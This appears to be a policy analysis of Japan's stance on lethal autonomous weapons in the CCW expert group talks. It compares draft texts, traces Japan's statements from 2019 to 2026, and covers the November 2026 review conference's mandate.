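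The elements are also stronger than the joint articles on the human role. They include a general requirement of human control, which the joint articles lack, though the joint articles do require a responsible chain of command and understandable controls. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the elements' affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. How much control this requires is debatable. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not understand the text to require constant direct control or to set any standard beyond existing IHL.

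The joint articles are stricter on development than the final elements. According to Human Rights Watch, the final elements dropped the references to design and development, the whole subject of Article 1 of the joint articles, and to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blamed several states for weakening the text, including Russia and the United States, a sponsor of the joint articles. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This requirement partly overlaps with predictability, but it doesn't ensure reliability, because a commander can understand that a weapon is unreliable.

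Neither text seems to prohibit targeting people. The ICRC found no such ban in the July draft, and neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch mentioned one in the adopted version. Like the joint articles, the elements create no legal obligations by themselves, at least as Türkiye understood them. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the November review conference did not settle the legal status of any future instrument.

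Japan told the group on 3 September that it was "broadly supportive" of the draft and had "some preferences", which it did not name. The draft still contained safeguards on reliability, which Armenia welcomed in the same discussion. Japan had asked for better predictability and reliability in 2024, but it joined the consensus on a text that mentions neither.

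## Why does Japan not press for a binding treaty, and where does it stand after November 2026?

Japan has not ruled out a treaty on LAWS, but it does not insist on one and has not taken part in the main joint calls to start negotiations. In 2019 Japan wrote that rules on fully autonomous lethal weapons without meaningful human control would be "intrinsically desirable", but it thought states would find it hard to agree on an effective binding instrument "immediately" because they disagreed about too much. It suggested starting with an outcome document that recorded their common ground, and added that this would not exclude other efforts later. By May 2024 Japan was saying that the outcome required "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules".

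Japan's 2019 objection was about timing, so it should weaken as governments come to agree, whereas in 2024 it treated legal form as secondary whatever the timing. Japan proposed making progress through non-binding codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations.

Neither paper expressly opposes a pre-emptive ban, and neither do Japan's November 2025 paper and September 2026 statement. In substance, Japan comes close to supporting one. In 2019 it described LAWS as weapons that did not yet exist, and in 2024 it wrote that states must not permit weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Prohibiting a weapon before anyone has built it is pre-emptive in the ordinary sense, but Japan has not asked for the prohibition to be in a treaty.

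### Would a treaty work without the major military powers?

Japan wants all the states concerned to take part, including those with advanced technology, because it thinks rules must be universal to be effective. It has good reason to worry that its neighbours might not join. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that when a UN General Assembly committee voted on a call for negotiations in October 2026, North Korea and Russia voted against and China abstained. If Japan joined a protocol that all three rejected, the new legal limits would apply to its weapons but not to theirs.

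But Japan has accepted this kind of imbalance before, as a member of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which China, Russia and North Korea have never joined. In October 2025 Japan's ambassador, who was due to preside over the mine treaty's annual meeting that December, encouraged states outside such agreements to join them, according to a statement from the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament. So Japan evidently thinks some weapons treaties are worthwhile even without the major powers.

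Japan could reply that LAWS matter more to its defence than mines do, since it hopes autonomy will make up for a shortage of personnel. Governments that feel threatened are less willing to accept limits that their rivals reject, and Japan could cite Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

A non-binding text does little to solve this problem, because if China ignored a political declaration, Japan's forces would still be following rules that China's were not. Japan could abandon a declaration more easily than a treaty. That may be part of the appeal, although Japan has never given it as a reason.

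The technologically advanced states also disagree. France, Germany and Italy, which belong to the G7 group of rich democracies along with Japan, have said they are ready to negotiate. Waiting for "the states with advanced technology" therefore mostly means waiting for a few of them, above all Russia and the United States.

### Does consensus make rules effective?

Japan argued in 2024 that, in a challenging security environment, developing rules by consensus is "key to ensuring the effectiveness of the rules". This is plausible, because an army is more likely to train its soldiers in rules its government helped to write than in rules its government voted against.

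The argument supports seeking wide agreement on the content of the rules, but it is a much weaker reason to let one state prevent the others from negotiating. Russia could let the others write a protocol and then decline to join it. By blocking the talks, it mainly spares itself the political pressure that a new standard would create.

The record of the CCW is also discouraging. The research institute SIPRI attributed much of the expert group's failure to adopt a substantive report in 2021 to Russia and a few other delegations, particularly India and Cuba. The chair had to issue the draft as a personal summary, so that year's review conference had little to build on. The parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That date is undisputed, though Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a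 treaty.

Supporters of a treaty have two ways around a veto. One is Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a protocol, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out. They may already have a majority. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 70 of the 128 CCW parties that had called for negotiations using the expert group's text. They would still need to agree on how the conference would make decisions. The other way is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine and cluster munition treaties did.

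Japan prefers to keep the talks in the expert group. In October 2025 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the group "remains the most appropriate venue". The choice is probably between weaker rules that Russia and the United States might accept and stronger rules that they would not. Japan's case for weaker rules is reasonable only if those two governments eventually agree to something that changes what armed forces do.

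### Unsettled definitions and civilian research

In 2019 Japan also argued that states had no common understanding of "autonomous", "lethal" or the form that human control should take. That was a fair description then, but it is a much weaker reason for delay now, because the expert group agreed on a characterisation of LAWS in September 2026, along with elements on human judgement and control. Japan had already become less insistent on a definition by 2024, when it thought that states could make progress "even if a definition of LAWS itself does not exist".

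States still disagree about what to prohibit. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC observed before the review conference that the expert group had confirmed general principles of international humanitarian law without agreeing on the content of prohibitions or restrictions. But negotiations are normally meant to settle such disagreements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wrote in their proposal for a protocol that negotiators should deal with the outstanding issues instead of repeating the same debate.

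Japan's worry about civilian research is more about what the rules would cover than whether they would be binding. In 2019 it pointed to the use of autonomous technology in industry, medicine and disaster relief, and opposed restricting research simply because someone could use the results in weapons. A treaty that covered only weapons would restrict less research than a vague voluntary code on "autonomous technology".

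The CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. The ban has not stopped surgeons from using lasers on people's eyes. Autonomous weapons are harder to separate from civilian technology, because both can run on the same software. A treaty would have to regulate the weapons and not the software, an approach Japan already favors.

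### Outside the call for negotiations

In 2022 Japan was one of 70 states behind a joint statement on LAWS at the General Assembly. It did not join the next large joint statement, which Brazil delivered to the expert group in September 2025 on behalf of 42 states. In that *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the 42 states called the chair's rolling text "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate" and said they were ready to move to negotiations within the CCW.

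Two months later Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted the same call as a working paper on behalf of 44 states. Neither Japan nor any other sponsor of the joint draft articles is among them. The campaign group Article 36 criticised one of those sponsors, the United Kingdom, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, arguing that its approach did not match the seriousness of the issues.

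Japan's reluctance about a treaty can't fully explain why it did not join the 42 states that called for negotiations on "an instrument", because they did not say it had to be binding. Some governments that support negotiations on this text have never explicitly supported a treaty, according to Automated Decision Research.

In 2019 Japan offered to work with France and Germany on an outcome document, since both had previously wanted a political declaration. By 2025 France and Germany had joined the call for negotiations, but Japan had not. Japan's November 2025 paper welcomed the progress on the rolling text "with a view towards gaining consensus" and did not mention negotiations. Japan has not explained why it did not join the call, but it may have cared more about which states still objected than about how many were ready to negotiate.

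Japan's next major statement, on 7 September 2026, was similar. Ichikawa (2026) called for norms that are "both universal and effective" and for rules "that can command consensus". The ambassador asked the parties to continue "substantive discussions" in the CCW and stressed that its membership includes major players. The statement does not mention a treaty or a political declaration, and it does not repeat the 2024 line about legal bindingness. These omissions leave Japan free to accept either form, but they are weak evidence that it has changed its mind, because short diplomatic statements leave out a lot.

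The General Assembly votes are limited evidence of Japan's view of a treaty. Japan was not among the 21 states that first sponsored the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, so Japan supported the resolution, abstained or did not vote. Even a vote in favour would fit its preference for effective rules over binding ones, because this resolution also left the instrument's legal form open.

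### What the review conference decided

The CCW parties met from 16 to 20 November 2026 with three main proposals for what the expert group should do next.

The United States wanted a non-binding text. It argued that states could revise such a text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also wrote that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions on LAWS, and that armed forces could use autonomy to reduce danger to civilians.

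The seven states led by Austria and Brazil wanted a protocol quickly. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their proposed mandate would have given negotiators three sessions in 2027. It listed no specific prohibitions, but negotiators were to build on the elements of September 2026.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise on timing, with a draft protocol due in 2028.

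| Proposal | What the group would write | Meeting days | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | 10 a year | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 |
| Seven states | Protocol | 25 in 2027 | Draft in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | 15 a year | Draft in 2028 |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument, legal form open | 10 a year | Report in 2028 |

The US proposal is close to the codes and declarations that Japan recommended in 2024, and it offers a clearer reason for them, namely speed. But its timetable doesn't support that reason very well. The last two CCW protocols on new kinds of weapon each took just under three years to enter into force. If the seven states had met their deadline and the parties had adopted the protocol in late 2027, it might have started to bind its first members in about 2030, only slightly later than the first version of the American text.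 (They could easily have missed the deadline, of course.)

Early in the week, according to Løvold, a clear majority backed Schialer's idea of a protocol by 2028. The parties spent the last night looking for wording Russia would accept. They considered a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Around 2:00 a.m. on Saturday they were discussing a text under which the group would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

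The final document asks the expert group to write, by consensus, an instrument whose nature the parties have not decided in advance. 日本時事新聞 summarised its main provisions:

- The instrument should set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS, and how to implement them.
- The group will consider whether states need to codify the law or develop it further.
- It will recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol, and report to their annual meeting in 2028.
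- It will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, with another ten days in 2028.

The parties also formally endorsed the September elements. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft the instrument itself, not just elements for it. But the recommendation on legal form needs consensus too, so the United States or Russia could block a protocol again in 2028. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Løvold thought states serious about protecting people would now have to look outside the CCW.

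### Where this leaves Japan and its partners

Japan attended the conference, but 日本時事新聞 found no record in the published documents of what Japan said there. Japan got most of what Ichikawa had requested in September. The expert group continues, stays within the CCW, and builds on what it has already agreed. That doesn't show that Japan opposed a stronger mandate, since Russia's objection would have produced the same result even if Japan had argued for a protocol.

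The United States has moved furthest from the other sponsors of the joint draft articles and was the only sponsor to vote against the October resolution. The sponsors have not clearly split over a treaty, though, since none of them had joined the 2025 call for negotiations.

Japan's 2024 position is close to the American one on legal form but differs on substance. The United States sees no demonstrated need for new legal restrictions, whereas Japan has said that weapons operating completely without human involvement "must not be permitted internationally". A voluntary text could express Japan's view but could not oblige any government to give up such weapons.

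If the expert group agrees on the content of an instrument by 2028, Japan's 2019 objection to a binding one will largely disappear, because the common understanding Japan said was missing will exist. Japan could still settle for a declaration under its 2024 position.
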